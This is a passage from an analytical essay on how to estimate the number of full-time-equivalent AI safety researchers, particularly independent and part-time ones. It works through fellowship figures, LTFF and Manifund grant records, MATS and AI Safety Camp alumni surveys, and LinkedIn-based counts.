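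The fellowship figures can be compared with the 2025 organisation-based count. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 604 technical FTE, plus 500 FTE at 49 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Another version of the analysis lists 489 non-technical FTE at 45 organisations. The combined total of about 1,100 is the right one to use because the fellowship list also includes both technical and policy programmes. The number of fellows is roughly twice that total, but on the third row's assumptions their work in person-years is between a quarter and a third of it.

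Adding even this smaller figure to the 1,100 could double-count some fellows, because the organisation list may already include them. One person can also fill two places in a year, for example by doing SPAR in spring and MATS in summer, which inflates the headcount but not the person-years.

A projection based on 2024 data may undercount SPAR participants, since Kairos reports that the programme has quintupled since it took over. Another 500 participants would raise the headcount by over 20%, but at ten hours a week they would add only about 31 person-years, less than a tenth of the middle estimate.

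Fellowship extensions affect the total more than part-time hours do. MATS planned for 120 fellows in each of its winter and summer 2026 programmes. If three-quarters of those 240 fellows continued for an average of nine months, their extensions would add 135 person-years, spread over 2026 and 2027. A thousand people working ten hours a week for three months would add fewer than 65.

### Estimating from money

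When nobody knows the hours or the months, spending offers another way in:

**Person-years ≈ money spent on researchers ÷ annual cost of one researcher**

The most convenient costs for this conversion come from an assessment that AISC's organisers commissioned, published in early 2024. The assessors used the LTFF's grants database to estimate roughly that funding a safety researcher cost about $80,000 a year. Grants that mentioned "upskilling", meaning study or practice to prepare for research, averaged $53,000 a year.

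The assessors wanted to compare the cost of training a new researcher with the cost of employing one, and a loose average was enough for that. They didn't explain which grants or years they used, or how they annualised stipends lasting a few months. Both figures are also nearly three years old.

These figures are still good enough to set a rough ceiling. The LTFF has awarded just under $35 million since 2017. Even if every dollar had gone to researchers, that would fund about 440 person-years at $80,000 a year, or an average of fewer than 50 FTE over nine years. At the training rate of $53,000, it would fund about 660 person-years.

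The fund spent at an above-average rate in the sixteen months to April 2023, when it paid out $12.16 million, according to Bergal and colleagues. At $80,000 per person-year, that would fund 152 person-years, or an average of 114 FTE over the period. The true number of researchers was lower, because the money also paid for a podcast, workshops, Manifold and support for blog readers' meetups. The total also included $316,000 for MATS, whose fellows an analyst would probably have counted already.

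Individual stipends show how far a single average can mislead. The last column below is what an analyst would infer from the money alone.

| Grant in the 2023 report | Time it paid for | Cost per person-year | Person-years inferred at $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner, alignment research, $220,000 | One year | $220,000 | 2.75 |
| Manifold, forecasting website, $200,000 | Three people for four months | $200,000 | 2.5 |
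| Solomon Sia, regulation of prediction markets, $71,000 | Six months | $142,000 | 0.9 |
| Vanessa Kosoy, alignment research, $100,000 | Half of a two-year stipend | $100,000 | 1.25 |

Assuming full-time work, the four grants paid for 3.5 person-years, whereas converting their dollar amounts gives 7.4. They are among the awards that managers chose to write up at length, and the fund had approved Turner's but not yet paid it, so they don't show what a typical grant looks like. The average across all 327 grants was about $37,000, which would pay for five to six months at $80,000 a year. That is a plausible length for a stipend, but many of the 327 weren't stipends.

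The method can also undercount. An earlier LTFF grant of $31,500 topped up Turner's twelve-month fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Dividing it by $80,000 a year gives about 0.4 of a person-year, but another funder paid the rest, so the grant may have supported a full year's work.

Pay policy also changes over time. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had been setting stipends roughly 30% below industry pay. He also thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to this field, he was reconsidering whether the fund could afford such rates. An average across those years mixes higher and lower stipends. More recently, the MATS autumn stipend of $5,000 a month comes to $60,000 a year, and the January 2027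 rate comes to almost $77,000 a year.

Programme budgets need a different divisor from stipends. MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, of which the summer stipend was only $15,000. Dividing $40,800 by $80,000 gives about half a person-year per fellow, but a twelve-week fellow supplies less than a quarter. The analyst should either divide stipend spending by a stipend rate or divide the whole budget by the programme's full cost per person-year, which is about $177,000 for MATS.

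Because of these problems, estimating FTE from funding works best as a check on a direct estimate. The OECD strongly recommends this kind of check when statisticians have to estimate FTE from administrative records. If an estimate based on a list of grantees comes to 60 person-years, but the funder's stipend budget could have paid for only 30, one of the inputs is wrong.

### Whether training counts as research

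These totals include time spent learning. A fellow may spend the first weeks reading papers and practising methods, and an upskilling grant may pay only for learning.

The argument for leaving training out is that FTE should measure work on the problem. Someone studying machine learning from a textbook isn't yet making alignment less neglected, and may never go on to do research. 80,000 Hours excluded people who were still "skilling up" from its 2022 estimate.

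Employed researchers also spend time reading and learning, and nobody subtracts those hours, so subtracting them for fellows would bias the comparison against fellows. The OECD counts doctoral students as researchers even though they are still in training. A planner interested in next year's workforce would also want trainees in the total.

The OECD counts master's students only if they are paid for research or a statistician can reliably separate a significant amount of research from their tuition. This suggests counting fellows' time on supervised projects and excluding coursework and self-study. Most of SPAR's hours would qualify, despite its many beginners, because, according to its *Mentor* page, SPAR requires a midterm and a final report from each project. Six months of study funded by a grant would be excluded. Where a programme mixes research and training, its timetable should give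 a rough split. As an illustration, if a quarter of the MATS summer programme were training, its 28 person-years would fall to 21.

Whether to count training can matter more than its share of spending suggests, because a person-year of training costs less than one of research. Suppose a funder spends $600,000 on research stipends and $400,000 on upskilling. At the two LTFF-based rates, each amount buys about 7.5 person-years. Training takes 40% of the money but supplies half of the person-years, so excluding it cuts the estimate from 15 to 7.5. An analyst who excludes training should still publish its total beside the research total, since readers planning budgets or mentoring will need it.

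### Whether unpaid time counts

FTE measures work, whether or not anyone pays for it. Leaving out unpaid time would exclude the postdoc, people living on savings, and nearly everyone in AISC and SPAR, which describes itself as a volunteer programme. It would also create false changes in the field's size. If AISC began paying stipends next year, the field would seem to gain a hundred people even if nobody worked an extra hour.

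The main argument against counting unpaid hours is that they are hard to verify. An employer or funder has some reason to notice when a paid researcher stops working, while a volunteer who promised ten hours may end up doing three without telling anyone. People living on savings have no advertised commitment, and their own recollection may be the only record of their hours. Unpaid work is also often done in the time left over after a job, and may produce less per hour.

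The OECD's totals can include unpaid researchers, such as retired professors who keep doing research at their old university and volunteers at non-profits. Volunteers count only if they have skills comparable to those of employees, their work is systematically planned, and the institution could not carry out the project without them. Many AISC teams could meet the last two conditions, since the participants do much of the work. The skills condition would exclude many newcomers. SPAR, for example, requires no previous research experience, and many of its successful participants had none.

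That skills test suits national statistics, where volunteers are a small exception. Here it would exclude much of the group under study, and analysts could not judge each person's ability from a participant list. Requiring evidence of work is more practical. Unpaid hours should count when a programme recorded the person's participation or the person produced something dated, such as a paper, a code release or a substantial post. These hours should be on a separate line, with low and high estimates, so that readers who distrust them can subtract them.

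Mentors need separate treatment. SPAR expects them to give 2 to 10 hours a week, and its spring 2026 mentors included people from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. An organisation-based count may already include those mentors as full-time safety staff. If so, their mentoring hours add nothing to the total, because each person is capped at one FTE. An independent researcher on a half-time grant is under the cap, so their mentoring hours should count if they go into the research itself.

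## Counting people from grant records

Grant records are the best public source on people who do alignment research without an employer. They usually give a name, an amount and a date for work that no organisation's staff page mentions. But each row describes a payment, and getting from payments to people takes six steps:

1. Collect the records of every funder that supports individuals, going back at least as far as the longest grants last.
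2. Keep the grants that pay for alignment research.
3. Split team grants into people.
4. Note how long each grant lasts and what share of full-time it pays for.
5. Group the grants by person.
6. Choose a date and count the people whose grants cover it.

Splitting has to come before grouping, because someone can share a grant one year and hold one alone the next.

The LTFF paid 327 grants, worth $12.16 million, from January 2022 to April 2023. Its report for that period is a good example to work through because it has at least a line on most of them.

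### From 327 grants to about 135

The public list of grants is incomplete. The page's text reports 327 grants, but Bergal and colleagues list only 261, worth about $10.0 million. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million between them, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. That makes 313 grants and $11.4 million, which leaves at least 14 grants and roughly $0.7 million unexplained. The page's heading gives 327 as the number of grantees rather than grants, so anyone who copied it would count every grant as a different person.

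About 135 of the 261 rows, sorted by hand, are grants to an individual or a small team to do technical alignment research or prepare for it. These include stipends, support for doctoral students, courses, and small sums for equipment or computing. Another reader might count 130 or 140, because some entries are vague, such as "PhD program support". About 20 of the 135 pay only for study, and nearly as many pay for both study and research, so a count of research should show the study grants separately.

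The other rows cover AI governance, biosecurity, events and many other areas. For example, the fund paid for a novel, a study of whether creatine improves thinking, and a summer school in Prague for 150 people.

A keyword search would be quicker than reading every row, but it includes grants that did not fund alignment research and misses some that did. Searching for "alignment" finds a stipend for coaching alignment researchers and a grant to store a copy of a research dataset in an Arctic archive. Searching for "alignment" or "safety" misses the grants for Alex Altair's work on a framework of optimisation and David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi's work on modularity.

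The recipient's name can mislead too. The table lists the fund's $316,000 for MATS under Victor Warlop's name, so it looks like a personal stipend. The $72,500 listed under Remmelt Ellen's name covered stipends for AI Safety Camp participants. Counting these rows as two people would be wrong, and the participants funded by the grants should be counted from the programmes' own lists.

### Teams and repeat grants

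Most of the 135 grants went to one person. When a team received the money, the grant's row doesn't always list everyone. Four people who continued their MATS project together are all listed, but the row for a grant that paid for three people lists only Sam Marks.

Once the named teams are split into individuals and repeat grants are grouped by person, the list contains 100 different named people. It also includes 34 anonymous grants and about seven unnamed team members. Any of these recipients could be a new person or someone already on the list, so the number of people is between 100 and about 141.

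Matching grantees by exact name can count one person twice. Maximilian Kaufmann received grants in April and November 2022, and a Max Kaufmann received another in March 2023. All three were for early-career alignment research, so they almost certainly went to the same person.

### How long the grants last

Of the 135 grants, 70 state a length. The median is six months, and the middle half run from four months to a year.

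| Stated length | Grants |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 3 |
| 3 to 4 months | 17 |
| 6 months | 26 |
| 7 to 9 months | 5 |
| 12 months | 15 |
| 18 or 24 months | 4 |

The typical length of about six months probably doesn't apply to the other 65 grants, which have no stated length. They are much smaller, with a median of $10,000 compared with about $29,000 for the rest. Many paid for a computer or a course, and some topped up a doctoral student's income. Ardysatrio Haroen, for example, received $745 to take part in an online machine learning programme.

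Grant lengths are also missing more often from the earlier records. Only 13 of 56 alignment grants up to August 2022 have a stated length, compared with 57 of 79 from September onward. Counting only grants with a stated length would make the number of active researchers seem to jump in the autumn of 2022, partly because the fund had started writing fuller descriptions.

Later reports can fill some gaps. The table gives no length for a $40,000 grant to Logan Smith in January 2022 for building language model tools to help alignment researchers. But *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes the same project, with the same amount, as a six-month stipend.

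Grantees can be counted as full-time by default, since the fund's managers wrote that they generally expected grantees to work full-time. Only one of the 135 grants is explicitly part-time, a nine-month stipend of $62,040 for Magdalena Wache. The size of a grant is not a reliable sign of whether the work is full-time. Iván Godoy received $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research in Buenos Aires, less than a tenth of what Wache received for part-time work.

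### Who was active on 1 January 2023

The table gives the month the fund decided on each grant, but not when the work began. If everyone started on the first day of the following month, 37 of the grants with a stated length would have been running on 1 January 2023, supporting 38 people. Six of these people had grants only for study, which leaves 32 doing at least some research.

| Assumption | People active |
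|---|---|
| Stated lengths only, starting the month after the decision | 38 |
| Stated lengths only, starting in the month of the decision | 34 |
| Stated lengths only, starting three months after the decision | 30 |
| First row, plus six months for grants of $10,000 or more with no length | 47 |
| First row, plus six months for every grant with no length | 57 |

The last row is probably too high because it counts every small equipment grant as half a year's work. Roughly 40 to 50 people seems reasonable for the grants on the public list. That is less than half the number of people who received one of these grants during the sixteen months, and well below the ceiling of 114 FTE that the fund's spending implied at $80,000 a year.

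Smith's grants show how the guess about starting dates can go wrong. If a six-month grant decided in January 2022 began in February, it ended in July. If the next one, decided in September, began in October, a snapshot on 1 September would leave Smith out. But Zhang and colleagues write that the fund had supported Smith for two years, with $40,000 every six months, so there may have been no gap. When consecutive grants are only a month or two apart, it is safer to ask the grantee or treat the work as continuous.

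These figures also omit grants from before January 2022. Three of the 70 grants with a stated length ran for two years, so a count for January 2023 should use records from at least the start of 2021. For example, the LTFF gave Amon Elders $250,000 in spring 2021 for a doctorate in computer science with a focus on AI safety. The doctorate was probably still under way in January 2023.

### Grants that are hidden, unpaid or never taken up

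The 52 unreported grants average about $27,000, close to the median size of the alignment grants with a stated length, so many may be stipends for individuals. If they resemble the public grants, about 27 are for alignment research, and about 8 of those would have been running on 1 January 2023 even by the narrowest reading of the table.

Nobody outside the fund can check whether the hidden grants resemble the public ones. People working on sensitive subjects have an obvious reason to ask for privacy, which would make the hidden grants unusual. But Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity just because having a public funding source can be annoying, and those grantees would be more like the publicly named ones.

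Anonymous grants are less of a problem, since they still have a description, an amount and a date. They work almost as well as named grants for a snapshot of a single fund, but an analyst combining several funders' lists cannot match them by name. Across all subjects, 69 of the 261 public rows are anonymous. Including the 52 unreported grants, more than a third of the fund's 327 grants had no public name.

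Other rows describe work that the fund hadn't yet paid for. The managers recommended $13.0 million in grants, about $0.84 million more than they paid. Five grants totalling $0.83 million probably explain the difference. The managers marked three as approved but unpaid: $220,000 for Alexander Turner, $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to start an organisation, and $10,840 for a workshop. They referred the other two, worth $501,000 together, to other funders for evaluation. Turner's row in the table doesn't show that his grant was still unpaid.

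Some approved grants never lead to any work. In the second half of 2021, grantees withdrew from three approved LTFF grants worth $102,000. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, still lists $10,000 for Dan Hendrycks for a competition to design better measures of happiness, with a note added a year later that he didn't take the grant. Few records are corrected in this way. The organisers of ACX Grants, a programme run through the blog Astral Codex Ten, chose 42 projects on a wide range of subjects in 2025. When they published *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), 40 of the winners had confirmed that they still wanted the money.

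### John Wentworth's funding in 2021

Even a complete list of a fund's payments can miss someone whose work the fund supported. In spring 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave John Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will tend to form many of the same concepts as humans. According to the fund's *May 2021* (2021), four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score.

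The managers backed Wentworth again later that year, with $50,000 for six months of general research. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explain in *December 2021* that the money came from a private funder. At the time, the managers thought such open-ended research might include work that their charity couldn't legally pay for. They still described the grant in their report and named it as one of the most exciting of the round. An analyst who added up the fund's own payments instead of reading the report would therefore miss Wentworth. Wentworth appears in the LTFF's records again in September 2022, with a one-year stipend of $180,000.

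In the same 2021 round, the fund itself paid Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. A count based on payments would therefore include Eziz but not Wentworth.

Independent researchers are more likely than organisations to be omitted in this way. The other grant that the managers sent to a private funder in that round was $60,000 for Peter Hartree to study independently and work on a few projects. They did so because it can be hard to prove that independent study benefits the public. A researcher with a narrow, well-defined project was more likely to appear in the fund's records than one free to follow their own ideas.

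Before the fund's managers made public reports optional in July 2021, they could send applicants who didn't want one to private donors. Those applicants might also be missing from both the fund's total and its list. The 52 unreported grantees of 2022 and 2023 are included in the total.

### LTFF data since April 2023

The last detailed report that seems to be available, by Zhang and colleagues, covers the eleven months to March 2024. The fund paid 141 grants totaling $5.36 million in that time. Of those grantees, 25 asked the fund to leave out their names and 13 asked for no public report.

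The pace had dropped from about 20 grants a month to 13. The fund was short of money for much of 2023 and accepted 19% of applications, compared with 37% in the earlier period. Some of the people it turned down will have found another funder or used their savings, so the drop in grants doesn't mean that a third of independent researchers had stopped working.

There seems to be no such report for 2025 or 2026, and the fund's lifetime total gives only a rough idea of what is missing. The five reports covering early 2021 to March 2024 account for 547 grants and about $22 million. EA Funds gives a lifetime total of 820 grants and $35 million, which leaves at least 270 grants and nearly $13 million for the fund's first few years and the period since March 2024 combined. Readers can look up recent awards in the public grants database, though it omits grants that recipients asked to keep private.

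The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will keep using that database. Its managers also plan to publish quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, that will include private grants only in aggregate. An analyst could use those totals to estimate how many people are missing from the public list.

The number of individuals each fund supports will be hard to compare. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund's grants typically start at $10,000. About a third of the LTFF's 135 alignment grants in 2022 and early 2023 were for less than $10,000. If the new fund makes few grants that small, its list of individuals will be shorter even if it supports as many full-time researchers.

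Some people who applied to the LTFF will appear in other records. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers moved almost all applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission. *Lightcone Commons* says it will handle grants to individuals as well as charities and companies, and its organisers expected to distribute about $20 million in their first round. They don't appear to have published the results yet. The results may list several funders for one person, because donors who want to support the same project split the cost. An analyst should count that person once and add the payments together.

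### Other funders' records

Manifund has the most useful open record after the LTFF's. It gives budgets to experts, called regrantors, who choose what to fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million, with each grant's month, amount and regrantor. The latest entries are from June 2026, so it is much more current than the LTFF's reports.

The record gives each contribution its own row, so the number of rows is a poor guide to the number of people. In November 2025, for example, two regrantors made three grants to one project, "Fund thebes' model tinkering". The record lists projects by title, so an analyst has to open a project's page to find out who did the work. It has no column for project length, and only two of the projects funded between April 2025 and June 2026 give a length in their titles. One of these, for three months of full-time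 work on Inspect, a software tool for testing AI models, received $10,000 in August 2025 and another $10,000 in September. An analyst who assigned three months to each payment would count the work twice.

Many of Manifund's grants went to organisations, films or travel. Others may have gone to people who already appear on a list of fellows. A $19,000 grant in May 2026, for example, has "MATS 10.0" in its title.

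Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a much larger funder. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* reports more than 570 grants, but the total doesn't show how many went to individuals. At least some of its money has gone to individuals. The LTFF's 2021 reports mention one person who had an Open Philanthropy grant to study AI, and another whose three-month Open Philanthropy grant the LTFF topped up. Anyone using Coefficient Giving's records would have to remove the organisations and then check the remaining names against the LTFF's list.

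The other large funders' records are less useful. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grant recommendations, most recently in *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), but these are for organisations. Longview Philanthropy supported 18 organisations through its *Frontier AI Fund* between December 2024 and September 2025, and shares the fund's report only with people considering donating more than $100,000. The UK AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 grantees of its Alignment Project, which has £27 million for alignment research. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so its list of grantees is probably more useful for finding academics than people working alone.

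## Counting people from alumni surveys and online profiles

Grant records don't show whether recipients kept working after the money ran out, and they leave out anyone no funder paid. Fellowship programmes have lists of everyone who took part. A programme can ask the alumni on its list what they do now, or an analyst can look them up on LinkedIn, personal websites and lists of publications.

Surveys can collect facts that public pages rarely have, such as how many hours someone works or when a stipend ends, but many people don't reply. Looking people up online doesn't depend on replies, but it works best for people with employers. With either method, whoever does the count has to decide which alumni to include in the total, what to assume about those with no data, and what "working on AI safety" includes. Any one of these decisions can double or halve the result.

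### The MATS survey of 2024

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. The 72 people who replied were 46% of those alumni, so there were about 157 in all. Of the respondents, 49% (35 people) said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% (21 people) said they were doing alignment research independently.

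Few published figures separate independent researchers from employed ones, which makes the 29% valuable. But it is a headcount, and MATS did not publish how many hours these people worked. MATS quoted some respondents' descriptions of their work. One was a postdoc working on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time, like the invented postdoc in the first section. Another was back at Imperial College, trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a doctoral project, and a third was working on an AI Safety Camp project.

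MATS didn't say which category each of these people chose. A doctoral student whose university pays for alignment research is employed to do it, but might still tick "independently" because nobody sets the topic. The 21 independents supplied 21 FTE if they all worked full-time, but about 15 if seven of them worked five hours a week in their spare time.

Company staff were also hard to classify. People on safety teams at AI companies generally chose the alignment category, but some also ticked "working/interning on AI capabilities", which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS first reported that five respondents, or 7%, worked on capabilities, and later corrected this to one person, or 1.4%. It excluded two of the five because they hadn't completed a programme in the period the survey covered, and two who had because they replied in September 2024, after it had closed the data. Including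 the two late respondents would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS left them out because other alumni who had also replied late would still be missing.

The same few replies can produce 7%, 4.1% or 1.4%, depending on whose answers are counted. Even the remaining three cases are debatable, since one of the three respondents described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

### What the missing replies could change

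About 85 alumni didn't answer the survey. The extreme assumptions about them give firm limits:

**Lowest possible share = respondents doing the work ÷ all alumni**

**Highest possible share = (respondents doing the work + non-respondents) ÷ all alumni**

| Assumption about the 85 who didn't reply | Working on alignment, employed or independent | Independent only |
|---|---|---|
| None of them | 56 people (36%) | 21 people (13%) |
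| Half the respondents' rate | 89 (57%) | 33 (21%) |
| The same rate as respondents | 122 (78%) | 46 (29%) |
| All of them | 141 (90%) | 106 (68%) |

MATS's headline figure of 78% is correct for the alumni who replied. Among all alumni, the figure could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, and the number of independent researchers could be from 21 to 106.

Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true combined share was probably below 78%. The direction of the error is harder to guess for independents. They may be more likely to reply than engineers at large companies because they value the contact with MATS, but those whose stipends have just ended may not want to fill in a form about career progress.

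A conventional margin of error would leave out most of this uncertainty. If the 72 respondents were a random sample of the 157 alumni, the 29% would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points, or 34 to 58 independents. But that margin covers only random sampling error, not the possible bias from alumni choosing whether to respond.

A programme can narrow the range with little effort by following up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply, which is more useful here than getting the same number of answers from whoever responds to a reminder. If MATS had randomly picked 20 of the 85, contacted them through mentors and friends until all had answered, and found four independents, that 20% rate would imply 17 among the 85 and 38 in total. Because the sample is small, the 95% range would still run from about 26 to 58 independents, but that is much narrower than 21 to 106.

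### MATS's 80% figure

When a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies, someone from MATS replied that the survey data was incomplete. They said MATS was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, which was usually public, and would share the results. A figure of 80% has since appeared in several places, most likely from this research. MATS doesn't seem to have published the method, the date of the search or the number of alumni it couldn't find.

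The wording of the claim also varies. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, wrote while raising money for 2026 that 80% of alumni from before 2025 "work on AI safety". In its notice for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS dropped the date and said about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. MATS restored the date restriction in its call for the autumn cohort.

The date matters because the programme has grown so quickly. Kidd counted 446 alumni in all. MATS was taking about 100 fellows twice a year, so if its 2025 cohorts had 200 fellows in total, only about 250 alumni were from before 2025, and 80% of those is about 200 people. Applying the percentage to all 446 alumni would give 357, an overcount of more than 150.

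Kidd gave a third version in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community, with Ryan Kidd of MATS*. He applied the 80% figure to all 446 and said these people had gone on to "permanent jobs in AI safety". He then added that some were independent researchers on grants from funders such as Coefficient Giving or the LTFF.

A listener who missed that addition would assume that an organisation-based count already includes all these people. In the 2024 survey, 21 of the 56 respondents working on alignment (more than a third) were independent. The proportion may be lower now, since many alumni have had more time to find jobs, but MATS has not published a newer breakdown.

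Without that split, we can learn little about the number of independents from the 80% figure. If it holds for the 157 alumni in the survey, about 126 of them work on safety. At least 35 of those are employed and at least 21 are independent. The other 70 could be either, so there could be anywhere from 21 to 91 independents.

The 446 also exclude people who only attended training programmes that MATS helped to run. Kidd estimated in The Cognitive Revolution interview that there were another 200 to 300. If none of them went into safety work, including them would cut the share from 80% to about half. MATS has a good reason to exclude them, since they never did the full fellowship, but another programme might count the same people as alumni, and the two programmes' percentages would then not be comparable.

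MATS's newer figure of 75%, for alumni from before 2026, may be lower because it includes the 2025 cohorts, whose members have had less time to find work or finish their degrees, and because MATS has changed its description of the work. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving.

The survey and the later research may have reached different people. Someone at MATS, citing career data collected over time, put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs at 8 to 1. Among employed respondents to the 2024 survey, it was 35 to 1. Alumni in capabilities jobs may have been less willing to answer the survey, or more alumni may have moved into such jobs later. MATS may also have classified jobs differently.

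### Looking alumni up on LinkedIn

An outside analyst used the look-up method on a larger scale, compiling 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships. They include 218 people from MATS, 118 from GovAI, and 84 from ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge. The analyst estimates that about 80% of the people profiled now work in AI safety, most of them in the non-profit sector.

The dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which the analyst thought was a third to a half of all alumni. That fits the programmes' own totals. The dataset's 218 MATS profiles are 49% of MATS's total of 446. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* gives a total of more than 200 fellows, so the dataset's 84 ERA profiles are less than 42%.

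Alumni without a profile in the dataset are effectively non-respondents, so the same limits apply. If the 647 with profiles are half of all alumni, between 40% and 90% of all alumni work in AI safety. If they are a third, the range is 27% to 93%.

The true share is probably below 80%, because people tend to delete a fellowship from their profile when it no longer helps them. A reader who noticed that more than half of MATS alumni were missing suspected this. Some senior researchers may also remove it to avoid messages from strangers, which would make the estimate too low, but the reader thought that reason was less common. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship when the analyst found them, and who therefore appear to work in AI safety whatever they do afterwards.

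The analyst used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. The analyst disclosed this and called the result directional. About 30 people worked at leading AI companies but weren't explicitly on a safety team. Classifying people by employer rather than job title might add all 30 to the count, a difference of 4.5 percentage points.

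This 80% does not independently confirm MATS's figure, because a third of the profiles belong to MATS alumni and both exercises probably relied on much the same public pages. If MATS's own rate is 80%, the other eight fellowships must also average about 80% for the overall rate to be 80%. One reader was surprised by the high figure, and the analyst agreed that it would be surprising if every fellowship kept as many people in the field as MATS.

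The figure also covers AI safety in general. GovAI, IAPS and Talos, which mainly train people for governance and policy work, account for 192 of the profiles. An analyst counting alignment researchers would have to remove most of these people and check the profiles from other programs one by one, since a technical fellowship can lead to a policy job.

### Why independent researchers are hard to find this way

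The LinkedIn analyst published no figure for independents. Producing one would be hard even on a careful second attempt, because a profile is much weaker evidence about an independent researcher than about an employee. If someone's profile lists Apollo Research as their employer, the company's staff page can confirm it. There is no such page for someone listed as an "independent AI safety researcher", who might be working full-time on a grant, applying for jobs, or living on savings and writing a post every few months.

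Profiles also go out of date. In ERA's alumni list, for example, Claire Dennis is at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but according to a longer profile on the same page, she has moved to Microsoft, where she works on AI governance. Both jobs are in the field, so a headcount would be right either way. Outdated profiles are a bigger problem when counting people on short grants. Among alignment stipends with a stated length in the LTFF's records, the median was six months. Someone who wrote "independent researcher" on a profile at the start of such a grant and never updated it may have left the field a year ago.

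People with another job cause the opposite problem, because their profiles show that job. The engineer who gives ten hours a week to AI Safety Camp and the postdoc who works on alignment at weekends would both appear to be outside the field. Kidd said that about 98% of MATS alumni were employed in some capacity. If 80% work on safety, another 18%, or about 80 people out of 446, have some other occupation. Some of them may well do alignment research in their spare time, but only a survey could identify them.

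Programmes' own lists of successful alumni are even less useful. ERA names 27 people and gives an organisation for each, because it chose alumni who were working at organisations it considered influential. The list doesn't show whether any of the other 170 or more fellows became independent researchers.

AI Safety Camp's list of its alumni's positions includes at least 47, among them 13 founders and seven internships. The organisers warned that they had listed only the positions they knew about, and that many more alumni were active in other ways, for example as doctoral students or independent researchers. The list can't be turned into a headcount, since one person may have been an intern in one place and an employee in another. It also doesn't show who still holds their position.

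Publications can fill some of the gaps. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment writing appears. A search of academic databases alone would therefore miss many of these people. Even a perfect search would miss some active researchers, because 56 respondents said they were working on alignment and only 49 had published alignment research, so at least seven of the 56 had not published any. A paper written during the fellowship also doesn't show that its author is still active.

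### Six results from AI Safety Camp

An assessment of AI Safety Camp, commissioned by its organisers and published in early 2024, used both methods. The assessors looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They chose these camps because all three were online and participants had had enough time to publish something. They also sent out a survey, which 24 people answered.

| What counts | Method | Result |
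|---|---|---|
| Works on AI safety or has a side project in it | Survey | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Has written anything on AI or AI safety, including forum posts | Look-up | 67 of 101 (66%) |
| Has a publication in AI or AI safety | Look-up | 48 of 101 (48%) |
| First published on AI or AI safety after the camp | Look-up | 21 of 101 (21%) |
| Says the camp was pivotal in starting alignment work | Survey | 4 of 24 (17%) |
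| Plausibly changed career towards AI safety after the camp | Look-up | 8 of 101 (8%) |

The assessors calculated one of their results from a total of 249 alumni. Applying the percentages in the table to that total would give counts ranging from about 20 to about 176 people.

Most of these rows measure how many new researchers the camp produced, rather than how many people work in the field. The assessors therefore excluded anyone who had published on AI before the camp, and they ignored papers that came out of the camp project itself. This left 21 people, or eight after removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That test is sensible for the camp's donors, but a field count should include a participant who was already an alignment researcher and still is one, and it should exclude someone whose first paper was on ordinary machine learning.

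The survey result is closest to the figure needed for a field count, but it counts jobs and side projects together. The 17 people would amount to 17 full-time equivalents (FTE) if all of them had full-time jobs in AI safety, but only about two if all of them had side projects taking five hours a week.

The camp's alumni survey also has the lowest response rate, with 24 replies from 249 alumni. Depending on the alumni who didn't reply, the share working on AI safety in any way could be as low as 7% or as high as 97%. The assessors suspected that people with strong feelings about the camp, good or bad, were more likely to reply, and they trusted the look-up more. They gave the number who called the camp pivotal as four in one place and five in another, and because the sample is so small, that difference of one person moves the share from 17% to 21%.

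Results from one programme don't transfer easily to another. A commenter on the assessment recalled that the 2018 AI Safety Camp admitted about 80% of applicants, while MATS in 2023 admitted about 3%. An analyst who has a follow-up rate for MATS but not for AI Safety Camp shouldn't use the MATS rate for both.

### Using both methods together

An introductory alignment course that ran in 2022 admitted 342 people. Its organisers searched for each person online, sent out a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 (36%, which they rounded to 37%) were working roughly full-time on AI safety. They had also checked the original applications and found that only 18 people were doing such work when the course began.

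Keeping all 342 people in the denominator makes this figure far more cautious than a percentage of respondents, because anyone who didn't answer and left no trace online counts as not working on safety. The 342 may also include people who barely attended, since the organisers kept poor attendance records that year. But the figure counts only full-time work, so it leaves out every part-time researcher. Part-timers can be a large group. When MATS followed up one group about five months after its programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work.

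A count of independent and part-time researchers should start by looking up alumni's online profiles, because this settles the easy cases. Alumni with a current post on a safety team don't need to be surveyed, and an organisation-based count should already include them. The survey can then focus on everyone else, including people with ordinary jobs, since some of them do alignment research in the evenings.

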